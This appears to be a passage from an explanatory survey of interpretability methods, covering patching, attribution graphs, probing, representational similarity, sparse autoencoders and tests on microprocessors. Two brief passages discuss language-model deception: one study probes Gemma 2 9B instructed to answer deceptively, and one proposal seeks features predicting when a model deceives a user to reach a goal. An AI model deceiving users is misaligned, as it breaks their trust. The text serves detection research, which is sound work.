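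The two directions can give different results. Suppose two heads each have an activation of 1 on the original sentence and 0 on the partner, and the score is 1 if either head is active and 0 otherwise. Restoring one head in the partner run raises the score from 0 to 1, but ablating one head in the original run leaves it at 1. If the score is 1 only when both heads are active, ablating one lowers it to 0, but restoring one leaves it at 0. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves in an idealised model that a component can be sufficient under patching even though no single ablation has an effect, and attributes this to redundancy.

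*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore treats the evidence for a circuit as strong if patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit preserves it and the effect carries over to new examples.

### Patching one path

Patching a component changes everything that depends on it, while path patching changes only what the component sends along chosen connections. Suppose component A has an activation of 1 on the original input and 0 on the alternative, component B computes 2A, and the score is A + 3B, which is 7 on the original input. Patching A everywhere lowers the score to 0. Patching only the direct path from A to the score gives 0 + 3·2 = 6, and patching only the path through B gives 1 + 0 = 1. So A contributes 1 point directly and 6 points through B. These contributions add up to the total effect of 7 because this network is linear, but in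 a real transformer the contributions of separate paths may not add up to the total effect.

Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to find which heads affect the output directly and which act through other heads. They could also patch only what one head sends to a later head's query. The query helps determine where the later head attends, but not what it copies from there.

### Estimating the effects from gradients

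Activation patching needs a new run of the model for every component it tests. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from gradients. The gradient ∂*L*/∂*a* is the rate at which the score changes when *a* changes slightly, and the estimate assumes that this rate stays constant:

effect ≈ (*a*′ − *a*) × ∂*L*/∂*a*.

Suppose the score is 2·max(0, *a* − 1) and *a* is 3, so the score is 4 and the gradient is 2. For an alternative activation of 2, the estimate is (2 − 3) × 2 = −2, which is correct. For an alternative of 0, the estimate is −6, but the true effect is −4 because the score can't fall below zero. If the original activation is 0 and the alternative is 3, the gradient and the estimate are both 0, but the true effect is +4.

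Integrated gradients reduces this error by averaging the gradient at several points between the two activations. Here the average gradient between 0 and 3 is 4/3, and 3 × 4/3 gives the correct answer of 4. Each extra point requires another backward pass, the calculation that yields the gradients.

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) uses the simple formula to score every connection in a network with two forward passes and one backward pass. The paper compares this method with ACDC, an algorithm that starts from the output, patches one connection at a time and removes those with little effect. Earlier researchers had published circuits for three tasks. Attribution patching recovered these circuits better overall, though ACDC did best on one task with one choice of score.

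The individual estimates were poor in the one task where Syed and colleagues compared them with true patching effects. R² was 0.27, and the estimates were about twice as large as the true effects. Finding the most important connections apparently requires less accuracy than measuring their effects. The researchers acknowledge that the published circuits are also an imperfect standard. They recommend using attribution patching to narrow down the candidates, then running ACDC on those that remain.

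*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) reviews other known errors and proposes a second-order correction. One of these errors is a systematic bias from the softmax, the step that turns attention scores into weights. Researchers can also use gradient descent to learn which connections a network can do without. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that this usually finds smaller circuits, but that the result depends on settings such as the learning rate.

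### How close are the matches with neuroscience?

Ablation is the counterpart of a brain lesion, and *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) treats it as one. In a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, lesions to the MLP layers caused a peak disturbance in the residual stream about ten times as large as lesions to one part of the attention layers did. In a smaller Gemma model, the ratio was only about two. Differences in the resulting deficits may therefore partly reflect the size of the disturbance. Neither kind of lesion changed the results of linear probes by more than 2%, so the damaged model still contained information that a probe could read.

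Ablating part of a network differs most from lesioning a brain in what happens afterwards. Songbirds that lost the brain area Nif recovered their songs within days, probably because other neurons adjusted their sensitivity. An ablated network's weights stay fixed unless someone retrains it, so in this respect ablation is more like brief silencing than a permanent lesion. Zero ablation can make a component look essential when the rest of the network depends only on its steady output. Mean ablation avoids this by leaving the steady output in place, which no lesion can do.

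Steering means scaling a network's activations up or down, or adding a chosen direction to them. It resembles electrical stimulation of the brain, and like stimulation, it can push a system into states it never normally enters. An electrode excites whatever cells are nearby, but researchers can steer one artificial neuron, or one direction across thousands of them, by an exact amount. They can also set an activation to a negative multiple of its normal value, whereas a biological neuron's firing rate can't go below zero.

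Path patching most closely resembles using light to silence the projection from one brain area to another. However, the light suppresses the whole signal, while path patching replaces it with the signal that the same component would send on a different input. Neuroscience has no close equivalent of this replacement, which would require recording the activity of every relevant cell on one trial and reproducing it on another. The experiments that reactivated memory cells in mice reproduced roughly which cells had been active, but not their exact pattern of firing.

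### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues traced their circuit backwards from the output. They patched each head's direct path to the logits and found three with a large positive effect, which they called name movers. These heads attend mostly to "Mary" and copy what they attend to. When they simulated each head attending fully to a name, that name was among the head's five strongest outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

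The next step was to find out why the name movers attend to "Mary" rather than "John". Path patching into their queries revealed four earlier heads that steer the name movers' attention away from the repeated name. These four heads depend on others that detect the repetition, some by attending from the second "John" to the first, and others by attending to the word after the first "John". The circuit therefore finds the names in the sentence, rules out the one that occurs twice and outputs the other.

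The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. With all other heads mean-ablated and the MLP layers left intact, the circuit retained 87% of the original logit difference. A circuit that performs well alone can still be missing parts that the full model uses, so the researchers also removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model and compared the scores. The scores were similar when the heads were chosen at random, but when the researchers searched for sets that would make the scores differ, the gap reached 3.09, almost as large as the whole effect they were explaining. Backup heads complicate the analysis because they take over when the name movers are ablated.

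The best evidence that the researchers understood something about the circuit is a prediction they made about new sentences. If the model relies on repetition to rule out "John", repeating "Mary" as well should cause more errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" made GPT-2 small give the wrong name a higher probability 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra sentence about John did not have this effect. The researchers concede that someone could have found these examples without knowing about the circuit.

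### Attribution graphs

The indirect-object circuit describes how a model performs one task, averaged over many sentences, and its parts are whole attention heads. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, presents a method for describing how a model answers a single prompt in terms of much smaller parts. Individual neurons often represent a mixture of concepts, so the researchers instead trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of the MLP layers using features, only a few of which are active at a time. The transcoder is related to the sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into such features. When the largest transcoder replaced the MLP layers of an 18-layer test model, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of test prompts.

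To study one prompt, the researchers add error terms that correct for the difference between the transcoder and the original model. They also freeze the attention patterns, so that each feature affects later ones linearly. The strength of a connection is the activation of the earlier feature multiplied by a weight. For example, a feature with an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.6 adds 1.2 to the input of the next feature. These connections form an attribution graph, which can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. Pruning typically removes about nine tenths of the nodes while reducing the behaviour explained by only 20%.

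Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". It could have memorised the answer, or it could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas. The researchers grouped features with related meanings and found a path from "Dallas" to "Texas". The "Texas" features then combined with features for saying a capital to produce "Austin". The graph also contained a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model used both routes.

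Because the graph describes the replacement model, the researchers tested it by intervening in Claude itself. Inhibiting the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but left "say a capital" largely unaffected, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "say a capital" made it produce words that were not capitals. The researchers then ran the same question about Oakland and substituted the California features from that run for the Texas features in the Dallas prompt, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the answer depended on an intermediate step representing the state, since the prompt still said "Dallas".

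This example was chosen because the method worked on it. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then the graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Because the method freezes attention, it can show what information moves between tokens but not why.

### Sparse circuits among ordinary neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, questioned whether researchers need a second network. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta, on subject-verb agreement, using pairs such as "The parents" (are) and "The parent" (is). The sentences came in four types, including harder ones such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the noun nearest the missing verb differs in number from the subject. For each type, they used 300 pairs to find a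 circuit and 40 others to test it. The score was the difference between the logits of the two verb forms.

They ranked the components by estimated effect, kept the top ones and mean-ablated the rest. Faithfulness is the share of the behaviour that the circuit retains:

faithfulness = (score of the circuit − score with everything ablated) / (score of the full model − score with everything ablated).

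A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1. A second measure, completeness, applies the same formula to the model with the circuit removed, and its ideal value is 0.

Arora and colleagues' results depended on what they counted as a neuron. An MLP layer first calculates the activations of its neurons, then multiplies them by a matrix to get its output, which it adds to the residual stream. Earlier comparisons between neurons and learned features had used the coordinates of the output. Arora and colleagues used the activations instead and got circuits about 100 times smaller. They suggest that this is because each activation, unlike each output coordinate, passes through its own non-linear function, which encourages features to line up with individual neurons.

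When the researchers ranked components by integrated gradients, circuits of neurons were still somewhat larger than circuits of sparse-autoencoder features. The gap closed when they switched to relevance patching, a method described in *RelP* (2025). Relevance patching holds parts of the non-linear operations fixed at their values for the given input, and it needs only one backward pass, compared with ten for their version of integrated gradients. With this ranking, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, and around 100 were enough to control the behaviour. The approximation affected only which neurons were chosen, because the final tests used the original model.

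Arora and colleagues also repeated the Dallas experiment in the version of Llama trained to follow instructions. Their method selected 257 neurons, and they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same six groups as the features in Claude, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Steering five of the groups changed the model's top answer in the expected way, but steering the group for "state" did not. For most of 50 questions about state capitals, rescaling a single neuron changed the top answer from the capital to the state.

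On the agreement task, circuits made of ordinary neurons were just as small and faithful as circuits made of sparse-autoencoder features. This undermines researchers' earlier argument that circuits made of neurons must be large and tangled because single neurons have several meanings. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) still gives that argument as a reason to use sparse-autoencoder features. Neurons are also part of the original model, so they leave no reconstruction error to explain.

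A neuron can respond to many things across all text and still have a clear role in answering one question. For example, one neuron in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group responds to words ending in "un". The evidence comes mostly from short, simple prompts. A circuit of 200 neurons is still hard for a person to read, so *ADAG* (2026) groups and describes the neurons automatically.

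Ameisen and colleagues had already noted that their method could produce useful insights with MLP neurons, but they thought the transcoder's clearer and smaller circuits justified training it. Arora and colleagues point out that nobody had measured this advantage directly by using neurons in the same tracing method, and they want developers of new feature-learning methods to compare their features with neurons.

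## Which other methods came from neuroscience and cognitive science?

Besides interventions, both fields use methods that read activity without changing it, and frameworks for deciding what an explanation should contain. Interpretability researchers took some of these directly from neuroscience or cognitive science, while others seem to have arisen separately in each field.

### Decoders and probes

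Probing in interpretability research is the same procedure as decoding in neuroscience. *Interpreting encoding and decoding models* (Kriegeskorte and Douglas, 2018) explains it with a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog. A scanner records a person's brain activity many times for each picture, giving one number for each small cube of tissue. A linear decoder multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products and outputs "cat" if the sum is above a threshold. Researchers choose the weights that work best on some of the recordings and test them on the rest. If the decoder does better than chance in the test, the brain area contains information about which picture the person saw. A linear probe does the same with a network's activations.

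Success on these two pictures means little, because even the retina responds differently to any two pictures. To find out whether an area separates cats from dogs, researchers have to test the decoder on animals it was not trained on. If it still works, a single downstream neuron could probably read out the category too, since a neuron also adds up weighted inputs.

A linear probe can miss information that a network stores in a more complex format. But Davies and Khakzar (2024) warn in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* that a very flexible probe may memorise the right answers, so its accuracy can reflect what the probe learned more than what the network stores.

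Both fields use standard classifiers from statistics, and language researchers had their own names for the method. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) mention "auxiliary prediction" and "diagnostic classification" in *Amnesic Probing*. Language researchers therefore seem more likely to have invented probing independently than to have borrowed it.

A decoder's weights are easy to misread. Suppose a signal *s* is 1 for cats and 0 for dogs. Voxel 1 measures *s* + *n*, where *n* is random noise, and voxel 2 measures only *n*. A decoder with weights of 1 and −1 computes (*s* + *n*) − *n* = *s*, so it never makes a mistake. The two weights are equal in size, although voxel 2 contains no information about the animal.

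The same problem affects steering, because researchers often push a model along the direction of a probe's weights, here (1, −1). On average, cats and dogs differ only along (1, 0), the mean difference, so steering along (1, −1) also lowers the second unit, which is unrelated to cats. In 2014, Haufe and colleagues published a correction for brain imaging that multiplies the weights by the covariance matrix of the activity. If the noise has a variance of 1 and cats and dogs are equally common, the matrix has rows (1.25, 1) and (1, 1), and the product is (1.25 − 1, 1 − 1) = (0.25, 0), which points along the mean difference.

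Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, borrowed this result directly. They tested a range of directions between the two extremes for truthfulness and sentiment in three language models. To make the comparison fair, they adjusted the steering strength so that all directions disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text equally. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, steering favoured directions closer to the mean difference than probing did.

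### Information that a network contains but does not use

Both fields learned that a decoder can find information in a network that the network may not use. *Decoding the Brain* credits Williams and colleagues with one of the earliest signs of this in brain scans. The paper also recommends checking whether the decoded activity predicts people's behavior.

Grootswagers, Cichy and Carlson (2018), in *Finding decodable information that can be read out in behaviour*, tested whether decoders trained across much of the brain could predict how quickly people sort pictures. They used scans of 15 people who had looked at 92 pictures of objects, and trained a decoder around each voxel to distinguish animate from inanimate objects. Another 50 people sorted the same pictures as quickly as they could. If the brain uses the same boundary as the decoder, people should sort pictures far from the boundary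 faster, because those pictures are easier to classify.

The decoder could distinguish animate from inanimate objects at 11,745 voxels, but distance from the boundary predicted reaction times at only 6,410 voxels for animate objects and at none for inanimate objects. The decoder could distinguish faces from bodies at 10,661 voxels, but distance predicted how quickly people recognised faces at only 226. Grootswagers and colleagues stress that even a correlation with reaction times does not imply a causal link.

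Elazar and colleagues tested whether grammatical information in BERT, an early language model that predicts words from their context, affects its predictions. They trained a linear probe to read out a grammatical property, removed the direction the probe used, and repeated this until no linear probe could do better than always guessing the most common answer. They then measured how well BERT predicted words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

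In this test, BERT's input included the words it had to predict, and it normally predicted 94% of them correctly. A probe was 85% accurate at identifying whether a word began a phrase, compared with 59% for guessing, but removing this information did not reduce BERT's accuracy. Removing information about detailed parts of speech, such as "plural noun", reduced it to 12%. Across six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate with how much BERT's predictions depended on the property. Elazar and colleagues removed the information just before the final prediction, so they suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers.

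The 12% figure was misleading. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment and found that the method removed 765 of BERT's 768 dimensions to erase parts of speech. Removing 765 random directions did even more damage. Two more precise methods removed only 45 directions and left BERT's accuracy at 65% and 71%, while removing 45 random directions had almost no effect. BERT therefore does use parts of speech, but much less than the original result suggested. The researchers lacked the data to repeat the test on phrase boundaries. The original phrase-boundary result is probably more reliable, because a method that removes too much should exaggerate a property's importance, and that test found that phrase boundaries had none.

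No current method removes exactly the intended information. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) found that all the leading techniques involve a trade-off between removing a property completely and leaving everything else intact.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested which parts of a truthfulness probe's direction Gemma 2 9B used when it was instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the model's activity into features, then ranked the features in two ways: by how closely they matched the probe's direction, and by how strongly gradients estimated they affected the model's answer. Only about 12% of the top features appeared in both rankings. Ablating 16 of these shared features changed 13% of the answers, compared with 6% for 16 features that matched only the probe and 1% for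 16 random features.

The shared features predictably had the largest effect, since the researchers had selected them partly for their estimated influence on the answer. The weak effect of the other probe features is more informative. Ablating them changed the probe's reading more than ablating the shared features did, so judging by the probe alone would have given the wrong idea of which ablation affected the answer more.

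Decodable information can also be used to control a model. In *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), adding a direction found by analysing hidden states reliably changed the language several models wrote in. Removing the direction did not fully erase the language's identity, so the models apparently represent it elsewhere too. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that relations between broader and narrower concepts were decodable in all four models tested, but in Qwen3 14B the decoded directions often had little influence on the model's predicted words.

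### Comparing systems by their distances

Representational similarity analysis compares how two systems organise a whole set of stimuli, whereas a decoder tests for one distinction at a time. For each system, researchers measure the distance between its responses to each pair of stimuli, then check whether the two sets of distances agree. This works even if the systems have different numbers of components.

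Suppose the stimuli are a black cat, a white dog and a black car. The table gives invented responses from a brain area with two voxels and from two layers of an artificial network with three units each, followed by the distances between the responses.

| | Brain area | Early layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to black cat | (2, 5) | (0, 1, 2) | (0, 1, 3) |
| Response to white dog | (2, 2) | (2, 1, 2) | (0, 1, 2) |
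| Response to black car | (6, 2) | (0, 1, 3) | (2, 1, 2) |
| Distance from cat to dog | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Distance from dog to car | 4 | 2.2 | 2 |
| Distance from cat to car | 5 | 1 | 2.2 |

In both the brain area and the late layer, the two animals are closest together and the cat and car are farthest apart, so the rank correlation between the two sets of distances is 1. In the early layer, the cat and car are closest together, perhaps because both are black, and the rank correlation with the brain area is −0.5. Three distances are far too few for a real comparison, but 92 pictures give 4,186 distances.

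Interpretability researchers borrowed representational similarity analysis directly from neuroscience. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, describe it as a way to test computational models against brain measurements and to compare individuals and species. *Representational maps in the brain* describes an influential study that applied it to scans of people and recordings from single cells in monkeys. Researchers could compare the distances between response patterns in the two species even though they could not have matched a human voxel to a monkey cell.

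Agreement between two systems is only limited evidence that they work the same way. They may produce the same distances through different computations, and the distances may reflect information that neither system uses.

### From photographs to sparse autoencoders

In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field proposed that many cells in the primary visual cortex respond to edges at particular orientations because the brain describes each scene using only a few active cells out of many. They trained a program to rebuild small patches of nature photographs by adding together patterns from a learned dictionary, with a penalty for using many patterns at once. The learned patterns looked like short, oriented edges, much like the stimuli that those cells respond to most strongly.

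A sparse autoencoder solves nearly the same problem for a network's activations. In its simplest form, training minimises

‖*x* − Σ *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ‖² + λ Σ |*f*ᵢ|,

where *x* is the list of activations, *d*ᵢ is the direction of feature *i*, and *f*ᵢ is how active that feature is. The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second penalises feature activity, and λ sets its weight.

The penalty is needed because there are more features than neurons. In the earlier example of superposition, two neurons represent three features whose directions are 120 degrees apart. These directions add up to zero, so raising all three features by the same amount leaves the neurons' activity unchanged. The same activity could come from feature values of (1, 0, 0) or (2, 1, 1). The penalty is λ for the first and 4λ for the second, so training favours the explanation with one active feature.

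Olshausen and Field's program had to search for the best combination of patterns for every image patch. A sparse autoencoder uses an encoder to calculate the feature activities in one step, which makes it practical for very large sets of activations. Interpretability researchers borrowed the idea indirectly, through dictionary learning, a branch of signal processing.

Olshausen and Field proposed sparse coding as a theory of what the brain does, while interpretability researchers use it as a tool for interpreting networks. Unlike a probe, it does not require them to name a concept in advance. But it produces a dictionary of features whether or not the network computes with them. Tiwari and colleagues used an autoencoder with 16,384 features, and it left a normalised reconstruction error of 0.21. They also cite comparisons in which sparse autoencoders did not consistently outperform other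 methods of probing.

### Fixed points and trajectories

The activity of a brain area depends partly on its own activity a moment earlier. Neuroscientists can treat the state of a population of neurons as a point in a space with one axis per neuron, and follow its path, or trajectory, over time. They look in particular for fixed points, which are states the system stays in unless something disturbs it.

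A simple system might have a single activity *h*, which changes at each step to 1.5*h* − 0.5*h*³. Its fixed points are −1, 0 and 1. From a start of 0.2, the activity goes to 0.30, 0.43, 0.61, 0.80, 0.94 and then almost to 1. Such a system could remember a decision, with 1 for "lick right" and −1 for "lick left". If an experimenter pushes the activity from 1 down to 0.4, it returns to 1 and the system keeps the memory. If the push takes it below 0, it moves to −1 and the animal licks the wrong way. The fly's compass can be understood similarly, with a ring of stable states instead of two.

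The mathematics is much older than either field, and neuroscientists have applied it to artificial recurrent networks as well as brains. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) explains that these networks read text one word at a time and update a hidden state after each word. The mathematics suits them because the update rule is always the same, so researchers can look for its fixed points.

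A transformer has no such hidden state. Researchers can follow the residual stream from layer to layer, but each layer has different weights, so they have no single rule to analyse. Text generation forms a loop, because each new token becomes part of the next input. However, the input grows with every step, so the model does not return to an earlier state in the way a recurrent network can. These differences are probably the main reason dynamical analysis has been less common for transformers.

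### Marr's levels

The neuroscientist David Marr argued that fully understanding an information-processing system requires explaining it at three levels. In his book *Vision* (1982), he used a cash register as an example. The computational level covers what the system does and why. A cash register adds, because the total should not depend on the order of the items, and buying nothing should cost nothing. The algorithmic level covers how it represents the numbers and what steps it follows. To add 17 and 25, it might add 7 and 5, write down 2, carry 1 and arrive at 42, or it might convert both numbers to binary first. The implementation level covers the gears or transistors that carry out these steps.

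Keller and Eisenmann point out that nobody can predict all of a language model's abilities from its training objective (the top level) or its chips and code (the bottom level), even though engineers choose the first and understand the second. Davies and Khakzar add that calling the whole forward pass "the algorithm" is trivial. A useful account at the middle level has to identify what the model's internal vectors represent and what operations it performs on them.

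Interpretability researchers have openly borrowed Marr's framework. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (He et al., 2024) surveys methods from neuroscience and cognitive science that suit each of Marr's levels, and asks researchers to consider the levels when they design and discuss their studies. It acknowledges that a single study may not be able to cover all three levels.

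*An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024) uses four levels of analysis and works through the example of factual recall. At the computational level, the model receives a subject and a relation, such as "France" and "capital", and must supply the attribute, "Paris". At the algorithmic level, the subject might raise the scores of "Paris", "Lyon" and "euro", while the relation raises those of "Paris", "Rome" and "Berlin". The model adds the scores and picks "Paris", which has the highest total.

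The extra level contains primitives, the basic operations from which the algorithm is built. Here the primitive is a key-value memory, in which a key detects a pattern such as "France" and its value raises the scores of related words. At the implementation level, either MLP or attention layers could store these pairs.

This framework is meant to prevent researchers from mistaking a location for an explanation. Earlier work had located factual information in the middle MLP layers of a GPT model, but a later study found that this location poorly predicted where editing would change a fact. Vilas and colleagues suggest that researchers may have assigned the wrong role to these layers because they had not spelled out the remaining steps. They also recommend severe tests, which a wrong account would be very likely to fail. One way to develop these tests is to try a method on a system whose design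 is already known.

Olah and others have argued for working upwards from the smallest parts without a prior theory. Vilas and colleagues reply that choosing which parts and behaviours to study already involves assumptions, and that large brain-mapping projects with similar aims delivered less than promised. This is a good reason to state the assumptions openly. However, Vilas and colleagues assembled their account of factual recall from earlier studies, so it is not evidence that the framework leads to better discoveries.

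### Reducing a neuron to three features

Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, describe many proposals for applying neuroscience to AI safety as embryonic. One idea at this stage is to simplify language models as Bast, Fruengel and colleagues (2024) simplified a cortical neuron in *Network-neuron interactions underlying sensory responses of layer 5 pyramidal tract neurons*. In rats, neurons of this type respond quickly to touch on any of several whiskers, and *An in silico framework for dissecting the mechanistic origins* notes that the origin of these responses was unclear for decades.

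The team started with simulations that had thousands of parameters for the neuron's shape and electrical properties. They restricted the problem to one condition, a passive touch to a whisker of an anaesthetised rat. Then they grouped the neuron's inputs in many different ways and searched for the simplest grouping that still predicted its output. Three features were enough to predict the simulated neuron's spikes with 97% accuracy: where on the neuron the active inputs were, how recently they had been active, and whether the neuron had just fired.

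The reduced model weights each active input by its location and timing, with inhibitory inputs making firing less likely. It adds up the weighted inputs, subtracts a penalty if the neuron has just fired, and converts the total into a probability of firing. Seven simulated neurons with different shapes and electrical properties all performed roughly the same computation. This finding applies only to this condition. When a rat actively moves its whiskers, the model needs additional features.

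One member of the team has proposed doing the same for language models. Researchers would choose a narrow situation that matters for safety, such as one where deceiving the user would help the model achieve a goal. They would then search for the smallest set of input features that predicts the model's behaviour in that situation.

No published work has tested this on a language model. It may fail, because a language model is far larger than one neuron and its behaviour may not have a simple description even in a narrow situation. Accurate prediction also wouldn't show that the features cause the behaviour. In the simulated neuron, the features describe inputs that physically drive its spikes, but a feature that predicts deception in a language model might only accompany the cause.

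## How far can a circuit claim be trusted?

Researchers can check whether a proposed circuit in a brain or a trained language model reproduces the behaviour, but they can't look up how the system really works, so a plausible wrong account can last for years. They can find out how often their methods give wrong answers by trying those methods on systems that people designed and already understand.

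### Lesions in a microprocessor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested standard neuroscience methods on the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Another team had photographed the chip and mapped the wiring between all 3,510 of its transistors, which are electrical switches. The map was accurate enough for a simulation of the chip to run real games. Jonas and Kording treated three of these games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours".

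"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" removed one transistor at a time from a simulated chip and checked whether each of three video games still started. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games, and removing any of the remaining 385 stopped one or two. By the usual logic of lesion studies, a transistor whose removal stops only Donkey Kong would be called a "Donkey Kong transistor".

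Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading", because no transistor on the chip specialises in a game. The transistors form simple parts such as adders, and a game depends on whichever parts its code happens to use. Suppose only Donkey Kong's opening instructions include an addition that carries a digit. Breaking the carrying circuit would then stop only Donkey Kong, although any program that adds large enough numbers would need it too.

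The lesions correctly showed which transistors each game depended on. It would be a mistake to infer a transistor's purpose from these results, and an easy one to make, because each game uses many of the chip's operations at once. Jonas and Kording think the lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation at every step.

Methods based on recording did no better. A few transistors switched on at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel drawn, as some visual neurons' firing rates do, but none of the five that Jonas and Kording examined directly helped to set the pixel's brightness. They also tried Granger causality, which treats one signal as influencing another if the first signal's past helps to predict the second. With this method they correctly found that the part of the chip that decodes instructions affects the registers,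 which hold numbers. But in Donkey Kong they also found an influence between two parts of the decoder that work independently, and in Pitfall they missed a real influence on the registers.

Jonas and Kording acknowledge that a brain is very different from a 1970s chip. They also tested what they call the naïve use of each method, and they removed single transistors rather than groups chosen to test a hypothesis about a component such as an adder. Their study is therefore strong evidence against inferring what each part does from a list of single lesions. It has less bearing on work like the fly compass experiments, which tested a specific account of how the circuit works.

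### Networks with planted algorithms

According to Northeastern University's summary of *Testing Methods of Neural Systems Understanding*, Lindsay and Bau argue that trying the same methods on artificial neural networks would provide a much-needed test of what the methods can do. Because they learn, artificial networks resemble brains more than a microprocessor does. But an ordinary trained network has no known answer to check the results against, so some researchers build one in.

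In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) wrote six algorithms that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first, and two look for duplicates by counting. They coded each algorithm directly into a transformer, then used an existing technique to make 100 variants of each transformer, with different designs and weights but the same algorithm. All 600 models were at least 96% accurate, so it was hard to tell from accuracy which algorithm a model used.

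Sun and Toneva test whether two models share an algorithm without first working out what the algorithm is. They make a copy of model 1 and alter parts outside its circuit, so the copy should still use the same algorithm. Then they check whether model 1's internal activity is more similar to the copy's or to model 2's, and repeat the test with a copy of model 2. If the models share an algorithm, each comparison should be equally likely to go either way, and the score approaches 1. If each model always resembles its own copy more, the score is 0.

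Models with the same planted algorithm scored high. Scores averaged 0.01 between sorting and counting models and 0.43 among the sorting models, so the score also reflects how closely algorithms are related. Sun and Toneva then applied the test to the indirect-object task ("Mary and John went to the store"). Earlier studies had found that the GPT-2 models and the Pythia models, another family of open language models, use different circuits for this task. The average score was 0.13 between the families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. Two of the Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models, and the researchers don't know why.

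If a method fails on a hand-written algorithm, there is little reason to trust it elsewhere. Passing is weaker evidence that the method will work on a real language model, because hand-written algorithms are probably tidier than what training produces.

### When removing a part does nothing

Even a perfectly executed ablation can mislead when components are redundant, as in the earlier example of two heads that could each produce the full score alone. This arrangement is called an OR gate. In the OR gate below, units A and B both have an activation of 1, and an output unit fires whenever A + B is above 0.5.

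| Units removed | A + B | Output | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 | – |
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Suppose a network needs either unit A or unit B to perform a task, but not both. Someone who removes one unit at a time, restoring it before the next test, will conclude that neither matters. Someone who removes unnecessary units one after another, without restoring them, will find a circuit that depends on the order of the tests. They will report B as the circuit if they remove A first, because B then becomes essential, and A if they remove B first.

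Testing pairs solves the problem here, but the number of tests grows quickly. The 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 sets of three, and larger models have many more heads.

In self-repair, other components change what they do when one is missing, as the backup heads in the indirect-object circuit do. B in the OR gate, by contrast, does the same thing whether or not A is there. Self-repair can happen within a single run of the model, without retraining, because later layers respond to what earlier layers have written. Suppose an early head adds 4 to the score of the right answer, a later head subtracts half of whatever the early head wrote, and the rest of the network adds 1. The score is 4 − 2 + 1 = 3. If the early head is ablated, the later head has nothing to subtract, and the score is 1. Ablating the early head therefore lowers the score by only 2, even though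 the head directly contributed 4.

Hu and colleagues cite a study by Rushing and Nanda in which later components partly compensated for ablated attention heads. The amount of this self-repair varied between inputs, so researchers can't correct for it by multiplying every result by the same number. They can compare a component's direct contribution with the total effect of removing it. A large gap suggests that the rest of the network has adjusted.

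A redundant mechanism can still be readable. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that making a language model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a researcher could still see what they contributed.

### The Lion King neurons

Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports an ablation in the language model Qwen3-32B. The model answers a riddle about the Pride Lands, the setting of *The Lion King*, with "Scar". After 18 neurons related to the film are removed, it answers "Simba", and the probability of "Scar" is 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers leaves that probability at 0.91.

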